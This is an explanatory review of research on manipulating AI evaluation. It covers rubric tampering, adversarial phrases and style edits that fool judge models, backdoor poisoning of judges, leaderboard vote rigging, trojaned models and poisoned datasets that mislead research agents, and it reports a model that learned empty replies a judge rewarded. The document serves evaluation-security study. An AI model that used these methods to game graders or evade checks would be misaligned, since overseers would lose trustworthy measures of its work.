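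The drift also carried over into models trained on the judge's verdicts. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs per domain under each rubric, then trained copies of small models to favour the preferred answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the copy trained on the altered rubric's labels won 40–43% of comparisons on helpfulness and 24–42% on harmlessness. One such model answered a question with only "Yes", and another refused to discuss what people find attractive in a partner.

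DeepSeek-V3 judged those comparisons, and its instructions for helpfulness repeat the original rubric almost word for word, which favours the copy trained on that rubric. But separate reward models, which don't use the rubric, also gave a win rate of around 40% on target material. Training on benchmark pairs alone also did harm, even though the judge's accuracy on those pairs hadn't fallen. Two rubrics can be equally accurate but wrong about different pairs, so training on them can produce different behaviour.

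### How well the evidence supports an attack

Ordinary sensitivity to wording is too small to explain the largest result. Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, which changed its verdict on 13% of response comparisons after a rewording and on 9% after an exact repeat. To lose 27.9 points of accuracy, a judge has to switch from right to wrong on at least 27.9% of comparisons. The smaller losses are within the normal rate of switching, but random switches go both ways, so their effects on accuracy mostly cancel.

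The altered rubrics also worked on judges that were not used in the search. With Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3, target accuracy fell in all eight tests, by 2 to 22 points. Benchmark accuracy fell in three of the eight, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On 1,000 pairs, drops this small could be due to chance, but a team that allowed no loss would have rejected those edits. When Ding and colleagues repeated the search with the smaller Gemma-3-12B, target accuracy again fell on every judge they tried, but benchmark accuracy also fell in half of the tests.

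For the random-rewriting baseline, DeepSeek-V3 wrote new rubrics from general guidelines without seeing any of the judge's results. Target accuracy fell in nine of twelve tests and rose in three, by up to 3.7 points. Ding and colleagues picked these rubrics, too, for their low target accuracy with Qwen3-14B, so the baseline shows the effect of writing rubrics blindly and then choosing a harmful one, rather than the usual effect of innocent rewriting. All three rises occurred with the other two judges, where that selection had less influence.

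ICLR lists the work under another title, *When Rubrics Backfire*, with an abstract that presents the drift as a failure of ordinary rubric editing and doesn't mention an attack. The experiments are better evidence that an attacker could cause the drift than that ordinary editing would. They show that a directed search finds harmful rubrics that pass validation, but they don't show how often a well-meaning editor would write one.

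The later rounds of the search seem to matter mainly for avoiding detection. On the third row's datasets, a simpler method that rewrote the original rubric only once, from the same kind of reversed examples, already cut target accuracy to 58.7%. But it also lowered benchmark accuracy from the original's 68.6% to 66.7%, and a validation check could have caught that drop.

It is also debatable whether the altered helpfulness rubric is wrong. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who compared the answers, and people often like longer ones. In the votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used for their own preference task, annotators chose the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, a user with a laptop problem asks for a short answer. The judge picks the longer response under the original rubric and the shorter one under the altered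 rubric, and many readers would consider the second verdict better. A fall in accuracy shows that the judge now agrees with the voters less often, which matters if the team wanted to predict their preferences, but it doesn't establish that the judge's new preference is bad.

The need for labels limits who could carry out this attack. Ding and colleagues describe the attacker's samples as small, but many teams have fewer than 2,000 labelled pairs from the target domain. A team with that many could have tested the rubric there and seen the loss at once, so the attack assumes an editor who knows more about the target domain than the people checking the edit. An insider or a labelling contractor might be in that position. The experiments also did not use the strongest judges available. Qwen3-14B and the Gemma models are mid-sized, and DeepSeek-V3, though larger, was not among the leading models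 of 2026. Stronger judges might follow an altered rubric less closely, or more closely.

Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards. Adding worked examples of correct verdicts to the judge's prompt helped in some tests and hurt in others. A majority vote of three judges recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 points, as one would expect when all three apply the same altered rubric. Requiring the edit to pass on a second benchmark cut the loss on real-world questions from 9.5 points to 4.3 but left the 27.9-point loss on harmlessness unchanged.

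### A brevity rule for the refund judge

Suppose the retailer's rubric rewards an agent that explains its decision and tells the customer what happens next. After complaints about long replies, a product manager changes the rubric to reward a direct answer and penalize any explanation the customer didn't ask for.

For a refund within the 30 days, this is an improvement, since "Your $60 refund is on its way" is all that most customers want to read. On day 41, an agent that follows the policy has to say that it can't pay yet, that a supervisor must approve the request, and when the customer will hear back, none of which the customer asked for. An agent that breaks the policy and pays at once needs only one sentence, so it scores higher under the new rubric.

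The team checks the edit on 200 labelled conversations: 180 simple requests and 20 late refunds. Under the old rubric, the judge matches the labels on 144 simple requests and 16 late refunds, or 80% overall. Under the new rubric, it matches them on 151 simple requests and 10 late refunds, or 80.5% overall. The edit passes, even though the judge is now right about only half of the late refunds. Approval rules for rubric edits would help only if the approver looked at late refunds separately, and even then 20 cases is a small sample.

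A saboteur who wanted a lenient agent to do well could propose the same edit and cite the same complaints. Someone who knows the refund policy might think of the edit without any search or labelled examples, but Ding and colleagues tested only rubrics written by a language model. Their judges also chose between two answers, while the retailer's judge passes or fails one conversation at a time, so the size of the effect could differ.

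A correct database scorer would still fail an agent that pays without approval. But a case needs a pass from both graders, so the new rubric would cause harm by failing the agent that holds the request and explains why. Suppose the new version of the refund agent leads by ten cases because it handles late refunds correctly. If the judge failed 11 of those conversations, the new version's score would drop from 420 to 409, one below the current version's, and the team would keep the version that breaks the policy.

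## Experiments on judge models: manipulated answers and poisoned training data

Most people who want a better score can't edit the rubric, because they don't have access to the judge's instructions. But they do write the answers it scores, and a few of them can influence its training data. In the formula R = P_θ(X, C), where C includes the rubric, these attackers act on the answer X or, through the training data, on the model's parameters θ. Nearly everything known about such attacks comes from researchers' experiments, although one weakness was discovered by accident.

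### Phrases that change a verdict

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text containing it. According to the review by Al Masoud and colleagues, the team built the phrase on a small open model, choosing the most effective word at each step, and then tried it on larger judges that the attacker did not need access to. Four-word phrases often made Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 give the top score regardless of the text's quality, with success rates of up to about 70%. Judges that compared two texts were harder to manipulate than judges that graded one text at a time. In a comparison, the phrase has to work whether the text containing it comes first or second.

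JudgeDeceiver, another attack from 2024, targets judges that pick the best of several responses. The attacker writes one response and doesn't know the others, so the method uses invented competitors as stand-ins. It then adjusts an inserted sequence to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ₁·L_verdict + λ₂·L_position + λ₃·L_fluency

L_verdict is high when the judge picks another response, L_position is high when the attack works only at certain positions in the list, and L_fluency is high when the sequence reads unnaturally. Tuning the sequence requires access to the judge's parameters. On four open models, the attack succeeded 89% to 99% of the time, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten injection. Sequences tuned on Llama 3 8B also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet (88%) and GPT-4 (79%), whose parameters are secret.

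An attacker may not even need to start from a real answer. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) built "null models", which return the same fixed reply to every question, and these achieved high win rates on automatic leaderboards. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) attributes those win rates to flaws in how the leaderboards ran their comparisons. In its tests on five judges, most of them from 2025, a null-model attack still raised scores by 0.4 to 1.1 points on average.

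### Empty answers that judges mark as correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a similar weakness when a training run failed. They were training a model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B as a judge that compared each answer with the reference answer. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). Most were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, but the judge kept marking them correct. The model had learned to give these replies because the judge rewarded them, without anyone planning an attack.

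Zhao and colleagues then collected ten such replies, including single punctuation marks, and submitted them to a range of judges as answers to questions from five datasets. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the reply. Because the replies contained no answer, every acceptance was an error.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Worst case for one reply on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
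| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a program that returned only these replies would score about 81% on average.

Ordinary validation wouldn't have revealed the problem. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people at a kappa of 0.88 and GPT-4o at 0.90. Teams that check a judge against human labels usually use answers from real systems, and few of those are blank.

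Larger judges were not always safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of the empty replies, far fewer than the 72-billion-parameter model. Al Masoud and colleagues say this is because large judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the reply, but Zhao and colleagues offer that explanation only as a preliminary hypothesis. Consistent with it, when they removed the question from the prompt and left only the reply and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, they fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see the question to assess answers of that kind.

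Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts gave inconsistent results. For Qwen2.5-72B, this method cut the false acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one dataset but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on school mathematics. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it more than tripled the average rate.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted no empty reply more than 2.9% of the time on any dataset, and it still agreed with people at a kappa of 0.90. None of the ten empty replies used in the test was among the added examples, so the judge hadn't simply memorised them. But those ten replies were fixed in advance, and Zhao and colleagues also found new phrases that fool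 GPT-4o by searching for ones with similar meanings. The near-zero rates don't show how often the retrained judge would accept replies chosen by someone searching for its remaining weak spots.

### Better scores from changes of style

A person reading the transcripts will notice an empty answer, but a sound answer in a more flattering style is much harder to object to. BITE, a method that Yang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, starts with a competent answer by GPT-4.1-mini. In each round, a helper model makes one of eight kinds of edit, such as lengthening the answer or adding formatting, and the attacker submits the result to the judge and sees the score. After 25 rounds, the attacker has a version tuned to that judge. The attacker needs access only to the judge's scores, not its parameters.

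BITE chooses each edit with a standard algorithm for trading off trial against reward. In every round, it picks the edit b with the highest value of

xᵀθ̂_b + α·√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the question and the current answer. The first term estimates the gain from edit b, based on BITE's results so far. The second term is larger when BITE has rarely tried that edit on similar material (A_b records those trials), and α sets how much BITE explores.

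BITE raised scores by about 1.3 to 2.0 points on average when the judge was o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B. The strongest of eight older attacks gained 1.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the judge, and nearly matched BITE on DeepSeek-R1. About 96% of attacks gained at least one point on a 9-point scale when the judge graded answers to factual questions one at a time. BITE improved the verdict in 65% to 79% of cases when the judge compared the answer with one from GPT-4o. The paper's headline success rate of "exceeding 65%" therefore applies to its hardest tests.

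The learning algorithm accounts for little of the gain. Picking edits at random succeeded on 91% to 95% of the factual questions where the judge graded each answer on its own, and even a single rewrite for fluency and clarity succeeded on 64% to 70%. Most of the gain seems to come from the edits themselves and from having many attempts. Some may also be luck, because the judge's scores vary and the attacker keeps the best of 25.

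Yang and colleagues say that the edits preserve meaning, but this is truer of some edits than others. GPT-5 rated the similarity between original and edited answers on a scale from −1 to 1, and edits that added length or bullet points scored 1.00. An edit that appends an invented citation scored 0.72, and one that can add a false claim that previous evaluators loved the answer scored 0.94. A careful grader should mark an answer down for a made-up source, so a judge that raises the score has made a factual error, not just favored certain formatting.

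The gains also depended on the judge. On a benchmark of automated paper review, BITE raised the average score from 5.67 to 7.63 with DeepSeek-R1 but only from 7.43 to 7.67 with o3-mini. Answers tuned to one judge usually worked less well on another. All five judges favoured longer answers and italics, but some rewarded special characters while others penalised them.

### Defences, and attackers who adapt to them

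A defence that stops a known attack may fail once the attacker takes it into account. One early defence measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is according to a language model. It detected Raina and colleagues' phrases moderately well, with F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.82. The JudgeDeceiver attack, which penalises unnatural sequences during its search, got past perplexity checks and a third detector, whose miss rates ranged from 40% to 100%.

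Yang and colleagues tested two defences against BITE, and neither worked even though the attacker made no effort to evade them. BITE's answers read like normal text, and a detector from OpenAI caught none of them, though it caught every injection in the baseline attacks. The other defence, style control, uses length, headers and similar features to estimate how much of a score is due to style, then subtracts that amount. On one benchmark, it changed the attacked answers' average score from 8.55 to 8.57.

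Randomly varying the wording of the judge's prompt reduced BITE's gain from 3.11 points to 1.77. BITE kept learning while this defence was running, so an adapting attacker still kept more than half of the benefit. Having a model rewrite every answer in a plain style worked better. On the harder benchmark, it lowered the scores of attacked answers from 8.50 to 5.51 and those of untouched answers from 6.09 to 5.45. This removed almost all of the attack's advantage, but it also lowered the scores of honest answers. Yang and colleagues applied the rewriting to attacks that were already finished. An attacker who knew about it could favour edits that survive rewriting, perhaps including invented citations.

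Maloyan and Namiot (2025), a study that Al Masoud and colleagues review, tested prompt injections on five models and found that the strongest defence was to use several different judge models. The attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on open models and 27% to 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Single defences failed in 32% to 67% of attempts, while a committee of seven models with different designs cut the attacks' success rate to between 10% and 19%.

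A majority vote among several judges helps only against attacks that usually fail, as with repeated verdicts from one judge. With seven independent judges, it would cut a 30% success rate to about 13% but raise a 60% rate to 71%. The judges' errors may not be independent, though. BITE's answers transferred poorly between judges, which supports using several judges, but JudgeDeceiver's sequences transferred well.

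RobustJudge, a 2025 study that Al Masoud and colleagues also review, compared 15 attacks and seven defences on 12 models. The choice of prompt template alone changed a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The best defences were screening answers with a second model and splitting the text into different tokens before grading, but the first is expensive and the second made the judge less accurate on honest answers. RobustJudge also tested attacks on PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba. Its built-in defences stopped conventional attacks, but attacks that combined optimised text with long irrelevant padding raised average subscores from about 1.5 to more than 6.0.

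None of these attacks works on a scorer that does not evaluate prose, such as the retailer's database check, but the judge model is still the only check on whether the refund agent explained the policy correctly.

Most of the judges in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still reports attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with success rates of 25% to 46%. Tests of such attacks on the leading models of 2026 as judges are hard to find and may not exist. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) comes close, but it measures the security of agents rather than the accuracy of grades. In its "paperaccept" scenario, which relies on fabricated authority, the attacker succeeded in none of 60 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, one of 60 against GPT-5.4 and 47 of 60 against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.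 In another scenario, however, Opus 4.6 revealed a secret in 38 of 60 attempts, more than either of the other models. Newer judges may well resist crude injections better, but it is still unclear whether they are also less swayed by style.

### Poisoning the judge's training data

Some teams fine-tune their own judges on collections of graded answers, many of them public. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, planted a backdoor in such a judge. The attacker needs influence over both the judge and the candidate, a system that the judge will grade. The attacker trains the candidate to include a trigger in every answer, such as a rare word or a particular writing style, and puts the same trigger into some of the judge's training examples, alongside top grades. The judge learns to give high grades to answers with the trigger and mostly grades other systems as before. In the pass-rate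 formula, this raises f for the candidate only, which is the kind of error that reverses rankings.

The main experiment used Mistral 7B as the judge. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 graded answers and poisoned 10% of them. The candidate then answered 80 questions, and the judge graded each answer from 1 to 5. They compared three levels of access:

| Access to the judge's training data | Example | Average score, rare word as trigger | Average score, writing style as trigger |
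|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal: writes texts but can't set grades | Planting web pages that a developer may collect | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 |
| Partial: writes texts and sets grades | A malicious annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 |
| Full: also chooses which examples to poison | Publishing a ready-made judge, or sabotage from inside | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 |

The answers were poor, averaging 1.6 to 1.7 out of 5 when GPT-4o-mini graded them. With full access and a rare word as the trigger, the poisoned judge gave 93.8% of them the top grade. With minimal access, the same trigger raised scores by about one point, which the paper calls "20% score inflation". The writing-style trigger and a third trigger, based on sentence structure, both failed with minimal access.

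The best-known result, which assumes the attacker has full access, is that poisoning 1% of the training data triples the attacker's score. Tong and colleagues report in their text that the score rose from 1.4 to 4.6, but their detailed results show a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, a little more than double. In the same results, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 45% to 22.5%, so a team that re-checked the judge could have noticed a problem. Agreement did not fall at 10% poisoning, but each test used only 80 answers, so some of this variation may be noise.

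Poisoning even 1% of 100,000 training examples means writing 1,000, which is a lot for one annotator. But an attack may not need a fixed percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly grows with the size of the training set. If that also holds for judges, a larger training set offers less protection than the percentages suggest.

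Judges that compare two answers were harder to poison. When an attacker with full access used a rare word as the trigger, the attacker's share of wins rose from 22.5% to 95%, but the other two triggers lowered it. A malicious annotator gained nothing with any of the three triggers. The successful attack also cut the judge's accuracy on clean comparisons from 78.8% to 53.8%, a drop that most validation checks would catch.

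Tong and colleagues also poisoned two judges used outside model evaluation. One was a small safety filter that classifies prompts as toxic or safe. It passed 45% of toxic prompts as safe before the attack and 83% afterwards (89% in the paper's abstract), while its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 92.7%. The other was a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. After they added a single token to 20,000 of its 200,000 training passages, it ranked a document containing that token first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for the clean version. These attacks seem easier to exploit, because anyone who can type a prompt or publish a document can supply the trigger.

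To sway a leaderboard or a company's release decision, an attacker has to influence both the candidate and the judge, which seriously limits the attack. Developers fully control their own candidates, but full access to the judge is much harder to get, and Tong and colleagues call such settings impractical. Full access is most plausible when a team downloads a finished judge from a stranger. A team that uses a large commercial model as its judge is closer to the minimal-access case, where the attacker plants web pages and hopes that the provider collects them. The measured gain in that case was small, and it still depended on poisoning a tenth of the fine-tuning set. Planted pages are very unlikely to reach that share of a leading model's training data.

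### Removing a backdoor by merging models

The poisoned answers were hard to detect. One method, which looks for words that make a sentence less probable, flagged 94% of the answers with a rare-word trigger but also 83% of the clean ones. Another, which looks for abrupt changes inside the model, missed every rare-word and style trigger. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the share of top grades only from 93.8% to 75%.

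Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced that share to 6.3%, but the average score was still 2.79, and the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell from 45% to 35%. The defence also requires clean data, and a team that has unknowingly trained on poisoned examples may not be able to tell which of its data is clean.

Tong and colleagues recommend merging, which averages the parameters of two models that developers have fine-tuned from the same base:

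θ_merged = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B

In one experiment, researchers merged two poisoned judges, one that grades single answers and one that compares pairs, giving them equal weight (α = 0.5). The merged judge gave none of the attacker's answers the top grade, and their average score fell from 4.90 to 1.62, close to its level before the attack. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose to 53.8%. Averaging apparently dilutes the parameter changes that carry the backdoor while preserving enough of each judge's ordinary ability. Merging also takes little compute, and some developers already merge judges to get one model that does both jobs.

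The paper's claim that merging brings the attack's success "to near 0%" is true only for grading single answers. When the merged judge compared pairs of answers, the attacker still won 58.8% of the time, down from 95%. In the minimal-access test, merging raised the attacker's share of wins from 31.2% to 46.2%. The tested backdoors were also not designed to survive merging. Tong and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on backdoor attacks against merged models but did not try such an attack on their defence.

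## Experiments on shared evaluation data: public votes, test sets and uploaded datasets

Poisoning a judge requires access to its training data, but anyone can influence some evaluation data by voting on public leaderboards, releasing models that other people then test, or uploading datasets to open repositories. Researchers have tried attacks through all three routes, nearly always in simulation. The best-documented problem on the live leaderboard is that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, which doesn't involve false votes.

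### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) opened in 2023 and became the best-known public leaderboard for chatbots. A user types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. The votes serve as the ground truth because nobody writes reference answers.

As Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, the site at first used Elo ratings, the system from chess, which adjust two scores after each match. It later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the scores to all the votes at once. Both assume the same relation between the scores r and the chance that users prefer model A to model B:

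P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

Suppose users have compared models B and C 100 times and preferred B 60 times. They have also compared A and C 100 times and preferred A 58 times. With only these votes, the gap between two models that have met is 400·log₁₀(wins/losses):

B − C = 400·log₁₀(60/40) ≈ 70 points

A − C = 400·log₁₀(58/42) ≈ 56 points

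B is rated 14 points above A, although nobody has compared the two. An attacker who wants A in first place can cast four votes for C over B. B's record against C becomes 60 to 44, its lead over C falls to 54 points, and A overtakes B even though none of the four votes involved A.

### Guessing which model wrote an answer

The attacker has to vote before the site reveals the models' names. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to identify the models from their answers. Asking "Who are you?" identified the model's family or developer more than 90% of the time. But Chatbot Arena discards votes when an answer reveals a name, so they also trained a basic classifier on word counts for each prompt, using 50 answers from the target model and 50 from others. With the best prompts, often in mathematics,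 coding or a language other than English, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models.

Half the answers in that test came from the target model, but on a site with more than 100 models, a given model appears in only 1% to 2% of comparisons. A 5% error rate would therefore produce more false alarms than correct identifications.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues then added false votes to a simulation built on about 1.7 million historical votes. The simulated attacker voted for or against the target whenever the classifier detected it, and abstained otherwise.

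| Target and change in rank | False votes | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o, third to fourth | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang, Nasr and colleagues say that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but pushing GPT-4o down from third took more than three times that. The number of comparisons measures the effort better, because the attacker has to request all of them and the site can count them. The vote counts are close to the number of times the target would appear by chance, so they seem to leave out votes cast when the attacker mistook another model for the target.

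Min and colleagues made the attack more efficient by using every comparison, as in the example with A, B and C. Their attacker identifies both models and casts whichever vote most improves the target's position relative to the model one place above it. In an idealised test, where the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 false votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared. Min and colleagues write in their abstract that "hundreds" of votes are enough to improve a ranking, but their main results use 20,000. The targets ranked around 92nd of 129 on average, and the gains may not carry over to models at the top of the table.

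In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 earlier votes, the attacker had to use a trained classifier to guess which model wrote each answer. The target model rose an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting history and three when the attacker saw only the public scores. Min and colleagues also tested their classifier on answers from the live site, where it identified the right model for 22 to 30 of every 30 answers, depending on the model and the prompts.

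Neither team cast false votes on the real leaderboard. Its operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate it, but this is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a careful attacker's votes look much like anyone else's.

### Making false votes more expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues split the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉·c_account + N·c_action + c_detector

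N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number one account can take before the site blocks it, and the last term is the one-time cost of training the classifiers. On a site without defences, one account is enough and each action is nearly free, so the attack costs about $440, almost all of it for the classifiers.

The site can raise the other two terms. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, and a rate limit forces the attacker to get more of them. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each comparison, at about $2.20 each, so the 45,000 comparisons needed to move a model from second place to first would cost about $99,000. A developer promoting its own model could avoid most of this cost by keeping a record of the model's answers or building a hidden watermark into its text.

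Detecting attackers by their votes is harder. A statistical test that compares each user's choices with those of honest users can catch an attacker who votes at random when the target model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those comparisons. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% ordinary votes cut the detection rate of their strongest attack to 20% while reducing its gain in rank by less than 15%. They also tried discarding every vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. Their attacks still raised the target six or seven places, and such a filter also discards honest votes for unlikely winners.

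Both teams warned the operators in 2024. By January 2025, the site had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding reCAPTCHA and logins. According to LMArena's leaderboard policy, last updated in September 2025, the ranking code and part of the data are public, which lets outsiders check the calculation. It is unclear how well the current defences would stop a careful attacker.

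### Rankings that depend on two votes

A leaderboard can be fragile even if every vote is honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. (The two Huangs are different people.) They estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores exactly. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but the method can miss others.

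Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first, and removing three changed which models ranked in the top five. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. In the two votes removed to change first place, the second-placed version had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Upsets like these affect ratings strongly because a rating changes most when the result is unexpected. Under Elo, a model expected to win 90% of the time loses nine times as many points from a defeat as it gains from a win. Unexpected results have a similar effect in Bradley–Terry fitting.

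Changing the leader on other leaderboards required removing more votes. It took 28 of 29,845 on Vision Arena, which compares models on images, and 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) on MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert graders. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because of its experts and carefully written questions. But their MT-bench data covers only six models, and wider performance gaps between those models might explain much of the difference.

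This study doesn't involve an attacker, and an outsider can't delete votes, though someone with access to the stored votes or control over the site's vote filtering might be able to. The result is better evidence that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied than that an attacker could change the ranking. Confidence intervals show ties of this sort, but in some of the arenas a model that was the sole leader even with the intervals taken into account lost that status when a few votes were removed.

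### Publishing only the best score

A developer can rise on a leaderboard without manipulating votes by entering several versions of a model and keeping only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that the site let some developers test versions privately without having to publish the scores. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

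Each measured score is partly luck, so the best of several tends to be too high. In symbols, for N versions whose measured scores vary,

E[max(r̂₁, …, r̂_N)] > E[r̂_k]

To see the effect on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The error margins of roughly ±20 points overlap, as expected for identical models. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

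The gain is larger when the versions differ. Two variants of a bigger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models scoring between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect but reported it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in their main text. Part of any such gain is legitimate, because choosing the version users like best is ordinary product development. The part due to luck stays in the published score unless the site collects fresh votes after the developer has chosen.

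Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and their complaint began with the treatment of one of Cohere's models. They want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the paper's team and promised improvements, but rejected at least one of the paper's claims as unsupported by evidence. In response to criticism that large developers' models appear in more comparisons, LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. This may explain the unequal number of votes, but it doesn't address whether developers should be able to withhold their worse scores.

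The operators were more critical of Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick, an experimental version that was customised to appeal to voters and differed from the model Meta released. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said that Meta should have made this clearer. They also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and announced a change of policy. The September 2025 policy limits the leaderboard to generally available models. This would exclude an entry like Meta's, but it doesn't by itself limit how many versions a developer can test beforehand.

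### A model altered to fail known tests

A publisher could also distort scores on fixed-question benchmarks by tampering with the model that testers download. *Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, simulates a publisher who damages an open model before releasing it, so that it does badly on well-known benchmarks. A short round of ordinary fine-tuning then restores much of the performance.

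The experimenters damaged the models in two main ways. One was training them on instructions paired with the wrong responses, which weakens their ability to follow instructions. The other was "unlearning", a family of methods that make a model less likely to give chosen answers. Unlearning on one dataset could also lower scores on many benchmarks, so the publisher wouldn't need to target each test separately. Across 15 models and six benchmarks, brief fine-tuning restored 64% to 142% of the original performance.

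The questions, the reference answers and the scorer are all correct in this attack. In the pass-rate formula, s and f stay the same, but the released model's true success rate p falls. The score accurately describes the file that the tester downloaded, and an audit of the benchmark would find nothing wrong. But the score doesn't show what the model can do after a little training. A research group might fine-tune the altered model with a new method, see a large improvement and credit the method, when most of the gain was recovery of lost performance. This isn't evaluation poisoning in the strict sense, because the dataset and graders are intact, but it can mislead a comparison just as badly.

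The range of recovery rates leaves room for doubt. A rate of 64% means much of the damage remains, while a rate of 142% means the fine-tuning must have taught the model something it couldn't do before. A tester could separate recovery from new learning by giving an undamaged copy of the model the same training, but outsiders wouldn't normally have that copy. The damage might also be noticed in practice, because a model that has become worse at following instructions would probably disappoint ordinary users too.

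### Research agents that find poisoned datasets

Attackers can also upload altered data and wait for someone to use it. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested this on AI agents that search for data, analyse it and write up the results. They altered genuine datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, to support false conclusions. The hiring data, for instance, ended in 2021, so they added invented studies from later years. They also gave each poisoned dataset a misleading README, the text file that describes its contents.

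The researchers stored the datasets in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, and gave the agents a search tool that made the repositories look public. One researcher altered the data, and another independently wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a dataset.

In 450 runs, the agents downloaded the poisoned data 84% of the time. A judge, which agreed well with a human on a sample of 45 runs, sorted the results:

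| Result | Runs | Share of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Full success: poisoned findings, no caveats | 223 | 49.6% |
| Partial success: poisoned findings with a caveat or partial detection | 44 | 9.8% |
| No success | 183 | 40.7% |

The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of 450 runs (6%). In 23 of those they blamed poor methods or reporting errors, and in the other four they recognised deliberate manipulation. Some agents criticised the genuine dataset by repeating false claims from the README, and one described the poisoned data as pre-registered, though nothing in the files suggested this.

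The full success rate was 62% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and 31% for Codex with GPT-5.5. A run counts as a full success if the false data affects either the reported statistics or the conclusion, not necessarily both.

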